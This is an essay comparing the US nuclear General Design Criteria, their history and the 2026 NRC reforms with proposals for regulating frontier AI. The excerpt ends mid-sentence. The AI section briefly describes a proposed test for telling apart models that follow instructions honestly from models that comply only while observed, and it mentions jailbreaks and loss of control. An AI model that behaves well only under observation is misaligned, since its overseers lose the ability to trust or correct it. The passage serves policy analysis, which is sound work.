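# The Nuclear General Design Criteria as a Model for AI Safety Requirements

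## What the General Design Criteria are and how a plant meets them

The General Design Criteria (GDC) are the minimum design requirements for water-cooled nuclear power plants in the United States. They form Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) adopted them in 1971, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory role in 1975. Most of the 55 criteria state what a safety function must achieve, such as cooling the fuel after a pipe breaks, and leave the method to the plant's designer. Some proposals for regulating advanced AI borrow this form, and others borrow different parts of nuclear regulation.

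The AEC wrote the criteria for light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, which hold in the radioactive fission products. The coolant system, a pressure vessel with pipes, pumps and valves, surrounds the fuel and keeps the water in. Both sit inside the containment, a structure that must stay essentially leak-tight during an accident. After the reactor shuts down and the chain reaction ends, the fission products keep decaying and producing heat. If the water escapes through a broken pipe, the fuel can overheat and destroy its cladding even though the reactor is off.

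### Goals and prescriptions

A goal-setting requirement states a result and leaves the method to the regulated party, while a prescriptive requirement specifies the equipment or procedure the party must use. The current criteria contain both kinds, as shown in the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the government's online edition of Part 50. GDC 16 sets a goal. The containment must form an "essentially leak-tight barrier" against uncontrolled releases for as long as accident conditions require, but the designer may choose its material, shape and thickness. GDC 55 prescribes isolation valves for each pipe that carries reactor coolant through the containment wall. The pipe must have one valve inside the wall and one outside. Each must be either locked closed or automatic, and a simple check valve may not serve as the automatic valve on the outside.

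Even GDC 55 lets an applicant show that a different arrangement is acceptable for a particular class of lines, such as instrument lines. A few other criteria also specify details, so "goal-setting" describes most but not all of the GDC. GDC 26 requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, one of them using control rods, and GDC 19 limits the radiation dose to control room staff during an accident to 5 rem.

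In *Nader v. NRC* (1975), a federal appeals court called the criteria "engineering goals rather than precise tests or methodologies". Oklo's *Considerations for Including Principal Design Criteria in the Licensing Basis* (2023), a white paper by a reactor developer with an interest in flexible rules, quotes that passage and a 1978 NRC decision that there are many ways to demonstrate compliance. Under a general provision of Part 50, a plant's owner can ordinarily choose whichever way of complying suits it best, although the NRC may prescribe a specific way if it finds that necessary.

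### From staff practice to regulation

The criteria began as an attempt to make licensing more predictable. In the mid-1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) appointed a Regulatory Review Panel to study its licensing procedures. The panel recommended that the AEC develop design criteria, particularly for the construction permit stage, when an applicant has only a preliminary design. The AEC's staff was already working on such criteria, and in November 1965 the AEC issued a draft with a press release. The AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967) describes that draft as largely a statement of principles and objectives that the staff had been using to evaluate applications.

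Twenty-two parties sent comments, among them Westinghouse, the governor of New Jersey and H. G. Rickover, who directed the AEC's naval reactors division. None objected to having general criteria, but they disagreed about what form the criteria should take. Some wanted only objectives, without implementation details, while others wanted something more comprehensive and specific. One view was that the draft contained only principles, not criteria.

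In July 1967 the AEC published a revised set of 70 criteria for formal comment. It said in the notice that they "would not add any new requirements" and were meant to describe the existing ones more clearly. The AEC was writing down what its reviewers already expected of designs they had licensed, rather than working out from first principles what a safe reactor would need, which matters for any comparison with a younger technology. This is the AEC's own account and needs a small qualification, because the staff later conceded that only "most" of the criteria added in the next revision merely spelled out older requirements.

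That concession appears in a staff paper written between December 1968 and the adoption of the criteria in 1971, included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*. The paper records how the staff resolved comments on the 1967 version. Several changes moved the criteria toward stating goals. For example, the staff removed specific temperature margins from the criterion on brittle fracture of the coolant system. Reactor manufacturers had wanted the AEC to delete that criterion, but later agreed to keep it in the more general form. Commenters also argued that where an engineering code existed, following it should be enough. The staff disagreed because nuclear codes were not yet mature enough, and many stayed in trial use for long periods. GDC 1 still requires applicants to evaluate whether the codes they rely on are adequate.

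The 1967 version of the criteria offered guidance to applicants for all types of nuclear plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1971 notice of adoption, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, made the criteria minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar in design and location to those that already had construction permits. For other types, the criteria remained guidance. The notice also cut the number of criteria to 55.

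| Group | Criteria | Count | An example from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Overall requirements | 1–5 | 5 | GDC 2: safety equipment must withstand earthquakes, floods and other natural phenomena |
| II. Protection by multiple fission product barriers | 10–19 | 10 | GDC 17: the plant must have both on-site and off-site electric power |
| III. Protection and reactivity control systems | 20–29 | 10 | GDC 23: the system that triggers a shutdown must fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state |
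| IV. Fluid systems | 30–46 | 17 | GDC 35: the plant must have emergency cooling for the reactor core |
| V. Reactor containment | 50–57 | 8 | GDC 52: the design must allow periodic leak tests at full design pressure |
| VI. Fuel and radioactivity control | 60–64 | 5 | GDC 62: physical means must prevent a chain reaction in stored fuel |

The gaps in the numbering are left over from the 70-criterion draft. In the NRC's *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B* (2002), J. N. Sorensen, a senior fellow of the agency's reactor safety advisory committee, explains that the drafters merged and deleted criteria but tried to keep some of the original order. Sorensen also counts 13 criteria that deal only with inspection or testing, so a plant must be designed both to perform its safety functions and to let people check that it can.

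The NRC and its predecessor have amended the appendix seven times since its adoption, most recently in 2007. The introduction still states that the development of the criteria "is not yet complete" and lists the same four unresolved matters as in 1971. An applicant must nevertheless address those matters in its design.

### How the criteria bind a particular plant

The GDC set the minimum for each plant's own principal design criteria, which a company must submit under 10 CFR 50.34 when it applies for a construction permit. The company must also submit the plant's design bases and show how they relate to the principal design criteria. Part 50 defines design bases as the specific functions that a structure, system or component must perform and the values or ranges of values that bound its design. For instance, if a principal design criterion calls for emergency cooling, the design basis of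 a pump would include the flow it has to deliver and how soon. *NRC R&D Grants* (Carte, 2024), a slide presentation by an NRC technical reviewer speaking for himself, describes a hierarchy that runs from safety goals for the facility to principal design criteria, then design bases, then equipment. At each level, the applicant has to show how the lower items satisfy the higher ones.

Once the regulator accepts the principal design criteria, the construction permit incorporates them by reference, and they bind the builder. Before granting an operating license, the regulator requires assurance that the finished plant satisfies them and that the applicant has justified any changes. A newer procedure combines the permit and the license, and the plant must then pass a list of inspections and tests before it may run. In practice, the distinction between general and principal criteria has mattered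 less than the law suggests. According to Oklo, many applicants copied the GDC as their own, so the GDC became the principal design criteria of today's plants by default.

According to the introduction to Appendix A, some plants will need additional criteria, and for others a particular criterion may be unnecessary or inappropriate. In the second case, the applicant must identify the departure and justify it. In July 2026 the NRC published a broad proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the rule would let applicants justify departures from the GDC inside the license application, without a separate exemption request. The NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to take up a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The proposal was still pending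 in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the executive order that prompted both.

### One criterion followed down the chain: GDC 35

GDC 35 requires "a system to provide abundant emergency core cooling". After any loss of coolant, the system must remove heat fast enough to prevent fuel and cladding damage that could interfere with further cooling, and to limit the reaction between cladding metal and water to "negligible amounts". The criterion doesn't specify a flow rate, a temperature or a number of pumps. The regulator adopted this wording through rulemaking, and it binds every water-cooled plant within the scope of the appendix.

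For reliability, the criterion's second paragraph also requires the system to work on the plant's own power supply when the grid is unavailable, and on grid power when the plant's supply is unavailable, in each case "assuming a single failure". This last condition is called the single-failure criterion. Appendix A defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its intended safety functions, and it counts several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure.

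Suppose a core needs a certain flow of emergency water. Two pumps that each supply half of it do not comply, because the loss of either leaves too little. Two pumps that can each supply all of it may comply, and so may three that each supply half. But if all the pumps take their electricity from one switchboard, a fault there is also a single failure, because it stops them all. The designer can choose the number and size of the pumps as long as the function survives. The AEC's 1967 draft was more specific and called for two independent emergency cooling systems. After commenters objected that two were not needed, the staff settled on one system with enough redundancy.

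Six of the criteria (17, 34, 35, 38, 41 and 44) contain the words "assuming a single failure", and a few others, such as GDC 21 on the protection system, express the same idea in different terms. Sorensen points out that the rule stands in for a reliability figure. The GDC do not specify how often a safety system may fail; they require redundancy and diversity on the presumption that reliability will follow. That presumption is weakest where redundant parts share a hidden defect, such as a design error in both pumps, that can lead to common-cause failure. GDC 22 partly addresses this problem by requiring, as far as practical, different designs or operating principles within the protection system. But the appendix still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" in the protection and reactivity control systems among its unresolved issues, along with the question of when the designer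 of a fluid system must assume that a passive component, such as a pipe, has failed, as opposed to an active one, such as a pump.

An engineer cannot test a design against "abundant" or "negligible". The measurable limits, or acceptance criteria, are in a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, which the AEC issued in January 1974, three years after the GDC. According to the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, calculations of a loss-of-coolant accident must show that:

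- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C);
- oxidation nowhere consumes more than 0.17 of the cladding's original thickness;
- the hydrogen from the reaction of cladding with water or steam is at most 0.01 of what would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can still cool;
- cooling continues for as long as the long-lived radioactivity requires.

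Section 50.46 states that these limits implement GDC 35. The hydrogen limit, for example, replaces the word "negligible" with a number. The last two items are still goals expressed in words, not figures. Here again the regulator decides, and the limits are as binding as the criterion.

Numerical limits also become outdated more easily than general goals. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits after research found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle. The research gave reason to change the limits but not the goal in GDC 35. The text in force in July 2026 still had the old numbers. The July 2026 proposal would instead let applicants propose alternatives to such fixed numerical limits.

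All five limits apply to calculated results, because the accident can't be tested by breaking the largest pipe of a working reactor. Section 50.46 permits two kinds of calculation. The applicant may build a realistic model of the accident, compare it with experimental data, estimate its uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. Or it may follow the eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models*, which is Appendix K to Part 50 and lists features that a model must or may have, beginning with the sources of heat it has to count. The applicant thus chooses between a goal-setting and a prescriptive method of analysis to meet a goal-setting criterion, and the regulator judges whether the resulting model is acceptable.

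Section 50.46 does not quantify "high level of probability". The NRC staff address gaps like this in regulatory guides, which describe one acceptable way to meet a rule. Guides are not binding, so an applicant may use another method and defend it. Carte notes that guidance becomes part of a plant's licensing basis (the documents and technical criteria on which its license rests) only if the applicant puts it there. But an applicant who follows a guide does not have to defend the method, so guides probably shape designs more than their legal status would suggest. Even the outline of the safety analysis report comes from a guide, Regulatory Guide 1.70, which has a section for the plant's conformance with the GDC.

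The applicant then uses the model to analyze a loss of coolant. This is a design-basis accident, so the applicant must show by analysis that the plant can withstand it before anyone may operate the plant. The applicant calculates enough breaks of different sizes and in different places to be sure of covering the most severe, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. For each break, it assumes the single failure and the loss of one power supply, and calculates the temperature of the cladding over time. If the worst case peaked at 2,250°F, to take an invented figure, the design would exceed the 2,200°F limit, and the designer would have to fit larger pumps, start them sooner or run the reactor at lower power. The resulting values, such as the flow a pump must deliver, go into the design bases and from there into the equipment specifications.

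The applicant reports the analysis to the NRC, whose staff review it independently and write a safety evaluation explaining their decision. Carte explains that the evaluation adds nothing to the plant's obligations. The owner is bound by the law, the regulations, the license with its conditions, and any orders. The safety analysis report has an intermediate status. The owner maintains it and may make some changes without asking, but needs the NRC's approval first for others, including any departure from the GDC. The staff may not base an approval on a voluntary promise by the owner. If the decision depends on the promise, the NRC must make it a license condition or have the owner write it into a document whose content and revision the NRC controls.

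Approved cooling models still turn out to contain mistakes, so owners must estimate the effect of every change to the model and every error they find in it. At least once a year, they must report the changes and errors that affect the calculated temperature. If the effect exceeds 50°F, they must report it within 30 days and include a schedule for a new analysis or other remedy. Effects in opposite directions are added together, so an error that raises the result by 30 degrees and a correction that lowers it by 30 count as 60. If a corrected calculation breaks one of the limits, the owner must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance. If the analysis itself does not meet the rule's requirements, the NRC's director of reactor regulation may restrict the reactor's operation.

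## How the criteria have fared in nuclear regulation

GDC 35 leaves its numerical limits to a separate regulation. Other criteria specify more of the design themselves. These five examples start with the least prescriptive.

| Criterion | What the text settles | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| GDC 11 | At power, the core's own physics must tend to counteract a sudden rise in the chain reaction | Fuel and core layout |
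| GDC 10 | The fuel must stay within specified limits in normal operation and in disturbances that the owner should expect | The limits themselves, if the regulator accepts them, and the margin |
| GDC 19 | Control room staff must receive no more than 5 rem in an accident | Shielding, ventilation and filters |
| GDC 28 | The analysis must cover certain accidents, such as the ejection of a control rod | How to limit the size and speed of the resulting power surge |
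| GDC 17 | Two physically independent circuits must connect the plant to the grid, one of them available within seconds of a loss of coolant | The routes of the circuits, which may share a switchyard |

The more specific criteria suit the plants their drafters knew. GDC 17 was written for reactors that need electricity to cool their cores. Westinghouse's AP1000 relies on gravity and natural circulation after an accident, so a second grid circuit would add little to its safety, and Westinghouse had to obtain an exemption from the requirement for one. GDC 19 sets a goal but also includes a numerical acceptance criterion, and changing the number takes a rulemaking. The NRC recounts in its July 2026 proposal that the 1967 draft only referred to the exposure limits for ordinary radiation work. Industry objected, and the AEC wrote in 5 rem instead.

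In the 2002 NRC study of the appendix, Sorensen sorted all 55 criteria by what they require. With a few exceptions, each calls for a function, for a margin or stability, or for inspection and testing. By that count, the GDC mostly specify results. But Sorensen also notes that they reflect reactor design in the mid-1960s, and this limits them more than the occasional numerical requirement does. The eight criteria in the containment group, for example, set goals for a containment structure on the assumption that the reactor will have one.

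### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has no counterpart to Appendix A. Its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the British system as goal-setting. Every nuclear site license carries 36 standard conditions, one of which requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the plant is safe to operate. ONR also publishes Safety Assessment Principles, which address many of the same topics as the GDC, including single failures and diversity, but these guide its inspectors and do not bind operators.

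The two countries also differ on when an operator has done enough. According to Sorensen, the NRC presumes that a plant complying with its regulations gives the public adequate protection. An applicant who has met every rule therefore ordinarily doesn't have to do more. A British operator must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court decision, that means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The operator has to argue that it has reached that point, without a list of requirements that would settle the question.

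British regulators used this freedom in 2009, when they objected that the control and protection systems of the EPR, a French reactor design, depended too much on interconnected computers. No British rule required a backup that worked without computers, but the designers added one because they could not otherwise convince the regulators that the design was safe. An American applicant would have more rule text to cite in its defense. The British approach needs regulators who can judge each argument on its merits, and it can be slow. In November 2025 a government-appointed taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton criticized the country's nuclear regulation as too complex and too risk-averse.

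### Fire protection

GDC 3, on fire protection, is among the more general criteria. Designers must minimize the probability and effect of fires, consistent with other safety requirements. They must use noncombustible materials "wherever practical" and provide fire detection and firefighting systems "of appropriate capacity and capability". In the early 1970s, reviewers had little guidance on how to apply these requirements to a reactor. They generally accepted a plant's fire protection if it complied with local fire codes and satisfied the insurer, much as they would have for a coal-fired station.

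On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam sealant, and the fire spread along the cables into the reactor building. It burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including over 600 for safety systems. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems because cables for supposedly redundant equipment ran close enough together to burn in the same fire. Operators used other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water, and the fire caused no significant release of radioactivity.

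Browns Ferry is an imperfect test of GDC 3 because the AEC issued construction permits for its first two units in 1967, and the NRC does not apply the GDC themselves to plants with permits from before May 1971. But newer plants were designed under the same general wording and with the same lack of guidance, so they could easily have had similar cable layouts.

The NRC issued detailed fire guidance in 1976 and reviewed the operating plants against it. Some owners disputed parts of the guidance, and in 1980 the agency turned the contested points into a binding rule, Appendix R to Part 50, for plants operating before 1979. Appendix R is prescriptive. Where redundant cables or equipment needed for shutdown share a fire area outside the containment, the owner must protect them in one of three ways:

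- a barrier between them that can withstand fire for three hours;
- more than 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier around one of the two sets, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

An inspector can check a 20-foot separation with a tape measure, whereas "minimize" set no measurable limit. But many plants already had cables closer together than 20 feet, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions to owners who argued that their layouts were safe anyway. In 1992 the NRC warned owners that Thermo-Lag, a material many plants had installed to meet the one-hour and three-hour barrier ratings, had failed fire tests. Those plants had complied on paper but lacked the protection the rule was meant to provide.

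Since 2004, owners have been able to choose a performance-based alternative, the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. It requires that a fire not prevent the plant from shutting down and keeping the fuel cool. Owners can meet this requirement by following fixed separation rules similar to those in Appendix R, or by modeling the fire and estimating the risk. Owners of nearly half of US reactors decided to switch.

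The goal in GDC 3 stayed the same throughout, but before 1975 it gave little protection because designers and reviewers had no agreed way to tell whether a plant met it. Appendix R supplied a crude one. Returning to goals became practical only after fire modeling and probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core, had matured enough for designers and reviewers to rely on them. A general goal probably needs an agreed way to check compliance from the start, even if the first version is a rough rule that a better method later replaces.

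### Criteria for other kinds of reactor

Companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or molten salt, for which the GDC are only guidance. Sorensen concluded that slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to such reactors and that the rest needed modification or replacement. Sorensen judged that GDC 10, on fuel limits, applies but the criteria on removing heat from the containment do not, and answered "maybe" for GDC 16, which requires a leak-tight containment.

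The NRC and the Department of Energy (DOE) began reviewing the GDC in 2013. The DOE's team compared the GDC with six types of reactor and proposed three sets of rewritten criteria: one for advanced reactors in general, one for sodium-cooled fast reactors and one for modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. The team also added criteria for hazards that the GDC don't mention, such as those of sodium coolant. After its own review, the NRC published the results in *Guidance for Developing Principal Design Criteria for Non-Light-Water Reactors* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.232. Each applicant is still responsible for developing criteria that fit its own design.

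Adapting a criterion to another type of reactor can change it substantially, as happened with criterion 16, on containment. A water-cooled reactor can release a great deal of steam when a pipe breaks, and the containment has to hold it in. In a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, each fuel particle has ceramic coatings that retain most of the fission products even at very high temperatures. The gas-reactor version of the criterion therefore replaces the essentially leak-tight barrier with a "functional containment", meaning several barriers, inside or outside the reactor and its cooling system, that together control the release of radioactivity. The version for sodium-cooled reactors still requires a strong, low-leakage structure around the reactor.

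Both versions serve the underlying purpose of GDC 16, but they require different evidence. The owner of a conventional containment can pressurize the building and measure how much it leaks. The case for a functional containment depends on how well millions of coated fuel particles are manufactured and how they behave in an accident. The NRC accepted this approach in practice in December 2023, when it issued a construction permit for Hermes, a salt-cooled test reactor by Kairos Power that relies on coated fuel as its functional containment.

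### Part 53

Regulatory Guide 1.232 still starts from the 1971 list of criteria. Part 53, which the NRC published in final form in March 2026 as a voluntary alternative to the older licensing rules, starts from safety outcomes for the public and has the applicant write the design criteria. The most far-reaching of three options that Sorensen described in 2002 was similar. It would have replaced the GDC with safety goals and criteria for acceptable risk.

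The eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, the part of the rule that governs design, sets out the steps. The regulation fixes the safety criteria the plant must satisfy and requires its safety functions to work during all the events considered in licensing. The applicant chooses the design features, human actions and operating programs that will achieve this. For each feature that is important enough to safety, the applicant must define "functional design criteria", which state what the feature has to do, and show that the feature meets them through analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or a combination of these.

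Suppose an applicant relies on coated fuel particles. It might classify the coatings as safety-related and set a limit of one failure per 10,000 particles at 1,600°C (the figures are invented). It would then have to show that the coatings meet that limit and that a plant with such coatings meets the safety criteria. Under Part 53 the regulator also has to judge whether the applicant picked the right functions and set the right limits, whereas under the GDC it has already decided which functions are important. Part 53 therefore brings the American system closer to the British one.

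Several requirements guard against a convenient choice. The applicant must search systematically for ways the plant could fail, using a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic method, and the owner must update that analysis at least every five years. When analyzing design-basis accidents, the applicant may rely only on safety-related equipment and permitted human actions. Part 53 also still requires every plant, whatever its design, to be able to stop the chain reaction and cool its fuel over the long term. Fifty years of experience with fires have changed the guidance and methods but have hardly changed the goal. The provision on fires repeats GDC 3 almost word for word, including "wherever practical" and "appropriate capacity and capability".

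### The proposals of 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency had 18 months to issue the final rules, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, so they were due in late November 2026. The July 2026 proposal to revise Parts 50 and 52 would change the GDC. It runs to more than 550 pages, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and the comment period ended on August 31. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so the existing text of Appendix A still applies.

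The proposal would alter the appendix in at least three places. The first change would add the new route for departing from a criterion to the introduction. According to NRC slides, this route would have a lower threshold than an exemption because the applicant would not have to show special circumstances. Westinghouse, for example, could have argued against the second grid circuit as part of its ordinary safety analysis. The NRC maintains that its review of the justification would not change. The second change would revise GDC 28 so that applicants no longer have to analyze the ejection or drop of a control rod and can propose a different accident.

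The third change would raise the dose limit in GDC 19 from 5 to 10 rem, and to as much as 25 rem for plants that can show a low enough overall risk. The NRC wants to allow more highly enriched fuel and higher power, which increase the calculated dose. It also argues that the present limit can harm the workers it is supposed to protect. The dose calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and to keep the result under 5 rem, owners may do extra maintenance that exposes workers to radiation. The agency acknowledges that too high a limit could let equipment deteriorate. Using its estimate of about one fatal cancer per 2,500 rem, an extra 5 rem would add a risk of roughly 1 in 500 for an operator who actually received it. That risk is small compared with the danger of an accident severe enough to cause such a dose, but the argument about maintenance would be stronger with figures for how much exposure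 the change would avoid.

Another part of the proposal, which bears on GDC 35, would let owners opt for a new cooling rule that divides pipe breaks by size. Today's requirements would still apply to breaks up to a certain size. The plant would still have to cope with larger breaks, including the complete rupture of the largest pipe, but its owner could use realistic assumptions and count on equipment that is not safety-grade. The analysis of these larger breaks would no longer have to assume a single failure or the loss of grid power. The NRC's reason is that large breaks are much less likely than small ones.

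Supporters say that the old rules have fallen behind the technology. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026) that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" so that the country can build reactors sooner. The agency estimates that the proposal would save it and the industry a total of $1.86 billion, before discounting. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a statutory body of independent experts, also supports the proposal in general terms. Its letter to the chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), endorses the new route for departures from the GDC and notes that designs must still have adequate safety margins and defense in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

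The same letter contains the most specific safety criticism. The committee warns that the drive to remove prescriptive requirements could "inadvertently introduce new safety vulnerabilities", and that the breadth and speed of the rewrite could leave contradictions in the rules. It also objects to a draft guide under which compliance with Part 50 would automatically count as adequate defense in depth. The committee argues that compliance is enough for large water-cooled reactors, because experience with those reactors shaped the rules, but that this is much less clear for a design with a new coolant and little operating history.

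The ACRS also found a gap in a provision that would let owners use numerical risk estimates to justify changing their plants without prior approval. Owners would have to document and justify their conclusion that defense in depth and safety margins remain adequate, but the draft guidance gives few criteria for judging adequacy. The committee recommended that the NRC audit early uses of the provision and adjust the guidance. Fire protection had the same problem in the early 1970s, but under this provision the owner would make the first judgment and the regulator would check it afterward.

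Outside critics have concentrated on the process. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power, accuse the NRC and the DOE of trying to speed up licensing "hastily and illegitimately". They were commenting on a related rule, which the NRC finalized in October. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the rule lets applicants for commercial licenses use test data from reactors built under DOE or military programs, though they must still meet every NRC requirement. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) notes that the executive orders have also raised questions about the NRC's independence, since they seem to give other agencies more say over reactor projects.

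In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the ACRS's role. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Nieh said this would focus the committee's expertise where it matters most, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the rule. First-of-a-kind designs, which the old criteria fit worst, would still get an independent review. But a departure from the GDC in a more familiar design might not, which would leave the NRC staff as the only people outside the company to judge it.

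## Proposals to set AI requirements in this way

No published proposal appears to name the GDC as a model for AI requirements. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing the AI systems that companies use internally, lists Appendix A, which contains the GDC, among its references. Proposals that cite nuclear safety mostly borrow its expert regulator, its burden of proof or its numerical risk goals. Other proposals would set broad goals for AI companies and let them choose how to meet them, as most of the GDC do, but they take this idea from the general theory of regulation.

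### What AI proposals borrow from nuclear safety

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern power plant safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most deal with the early years of the atomic bomb, arms races, or international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hatz describes the work on domestic safety regulation as relatively new. Some of it borrows parts of the nuclear system that have little to do with design, such as liability law and incident reporting.

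One can use nuclear regulation as a model without believing that AI threatens human survival. In the TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) took up the regulatory comparison but wrote that the case for extinction risk depends on a "hypothetical and unproven" prospect, that today's language models will soon lead to human-level AI.

In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) draw more on the nuclear regulator as an institution than on its rules. They argue that nobody can directly check a deep-learning system against a regulation, because its behavior emerges from training and not from a designer's specification. They would still delegate oversight to an expert agency, a practice they credit with success in aviation and nuclear power. They think effective AI governance will probably need a consolidated authority, licensing, mandatory disclosures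 about training data and modeling, and the capacity to intervene rapidly. They also call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified. A rule that accepted only such a proof would prescribe how developers must demonstrate compliance. Appendix K likewise prescribes a method for emergency cooling calculations, but a plant's owner can use a realistic model instead.

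*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying nuclear regulation's burden of proof to AI. A company developing high-risk AI would have to show that its activities keep each of several risks below a limit set by the regulator. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

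The company could draw its evidence from a model's outputs, internal workings or training. One suggested test would involve some models that follow instructions for honest reasons and others that do so only while they are being observed. The company would have to tell the two kinds apart by examining their internal workings on inputs where both give identical answers. The company would also present evidence about itself, such as its information security and its ability to respond to an emergency.

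The suggested limits have no time period and do not specify whether they apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model and companies released 50 a year, the total risk could reach about 1 in 2,000 a year. The proposal also moves directly from a tolerable level of risk to the evidence that a company has achieved it, without listing required functions in between. The GDC list functions that every nuclear plant must perform, such as emergency cooling and containment, but do not specify how much risk is tolerable.

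### The NRC's safety goals

American nuclear regulation does include numerical goals for risk, but they are in a policy statement. The NRC issued a first version in 1983, evaluated it and adopted the final one in 1986, 15 years after the GDC. The statement's general goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. The NRC uses two numerical objectives to determine whether plants achieve this:

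- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Both limits are therefore fractions of risks that people already face. In the US, other accidents kill roughly 5 in 10,000 people a year, and cancer kills roughly 2 in 1,000. At those rates, the objectives would allow a plant to add about 5 accidental deaths per 10 million neighbors a year and 2 cancer deaths per million.

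The NRC said the policy statement "was not a regulation". It influenced regulation indirectly, mainly through the guidelines the agency uses to decide whether to impose new requirements on existing plants. The goals also leave out the environment, workers and what the NRC calls safeguards, which include protection against theft and sabotage. The omission of safeguards is important for AI because deliberate misuse is one of the main risks the AI proposals address.

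Some AI papers misreport these goals. Wasil and colleagues write that plants must keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%, and explain only in a footnote that this is a percentage of certain other risks. With the round figures above, an absolute limit of 0.1% a year would be 2,000 times looser than the NRC's objective.

In *Taking control*, a set of recommendations addressed to the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) confuses the size of an increase in risk with its probability. In Miotti's version, a company must show that a reactor has less than a 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for nearby residents. A plant certain to cause one extra cancer death per 10 million neighbors a year would fail this test, although the NRC's objective allows about 20 times as many. A plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 of an accident that gave a tenth of its neighbors fatal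 cancer would pass, even though its average toll of 50 deaths per million a year would be 25 times what the objective allows. Both papers also overstate the goals' legal force by treating them as limits that individual plants must meet.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. The paper recommends a similarly indirect role for risk limits at AI companies. A company would decide how much risk it accepts, work out how a model could cause harm, and identify the capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. It would then rely mainly on tests for that capability, because it can measure capabilities more reliably than risks.

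For example, a company might refuse to raise the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. It might estimate that a model able to guide a novice through certain laboratory steps would exceed that limit. The company would then test each new model for this ability and add safeguards before releasing one that has it. Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform such decisions without determining them, since estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. The nuclear precedent suggests that a regulator can act despite this, since the AEC required plants to have particular safety functions long before its successor adopted figures for tolerable risk.

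### Starting with principles

The proposal closest in form to the GDC does not start from nuclear power. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin with high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as best practices emerged.

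The right level of detail also differs between requirements. A rule can already list the information that developers must report about their models. A requirement to prevent misuse should instead set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), because the most effective techniques keep changing.

The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

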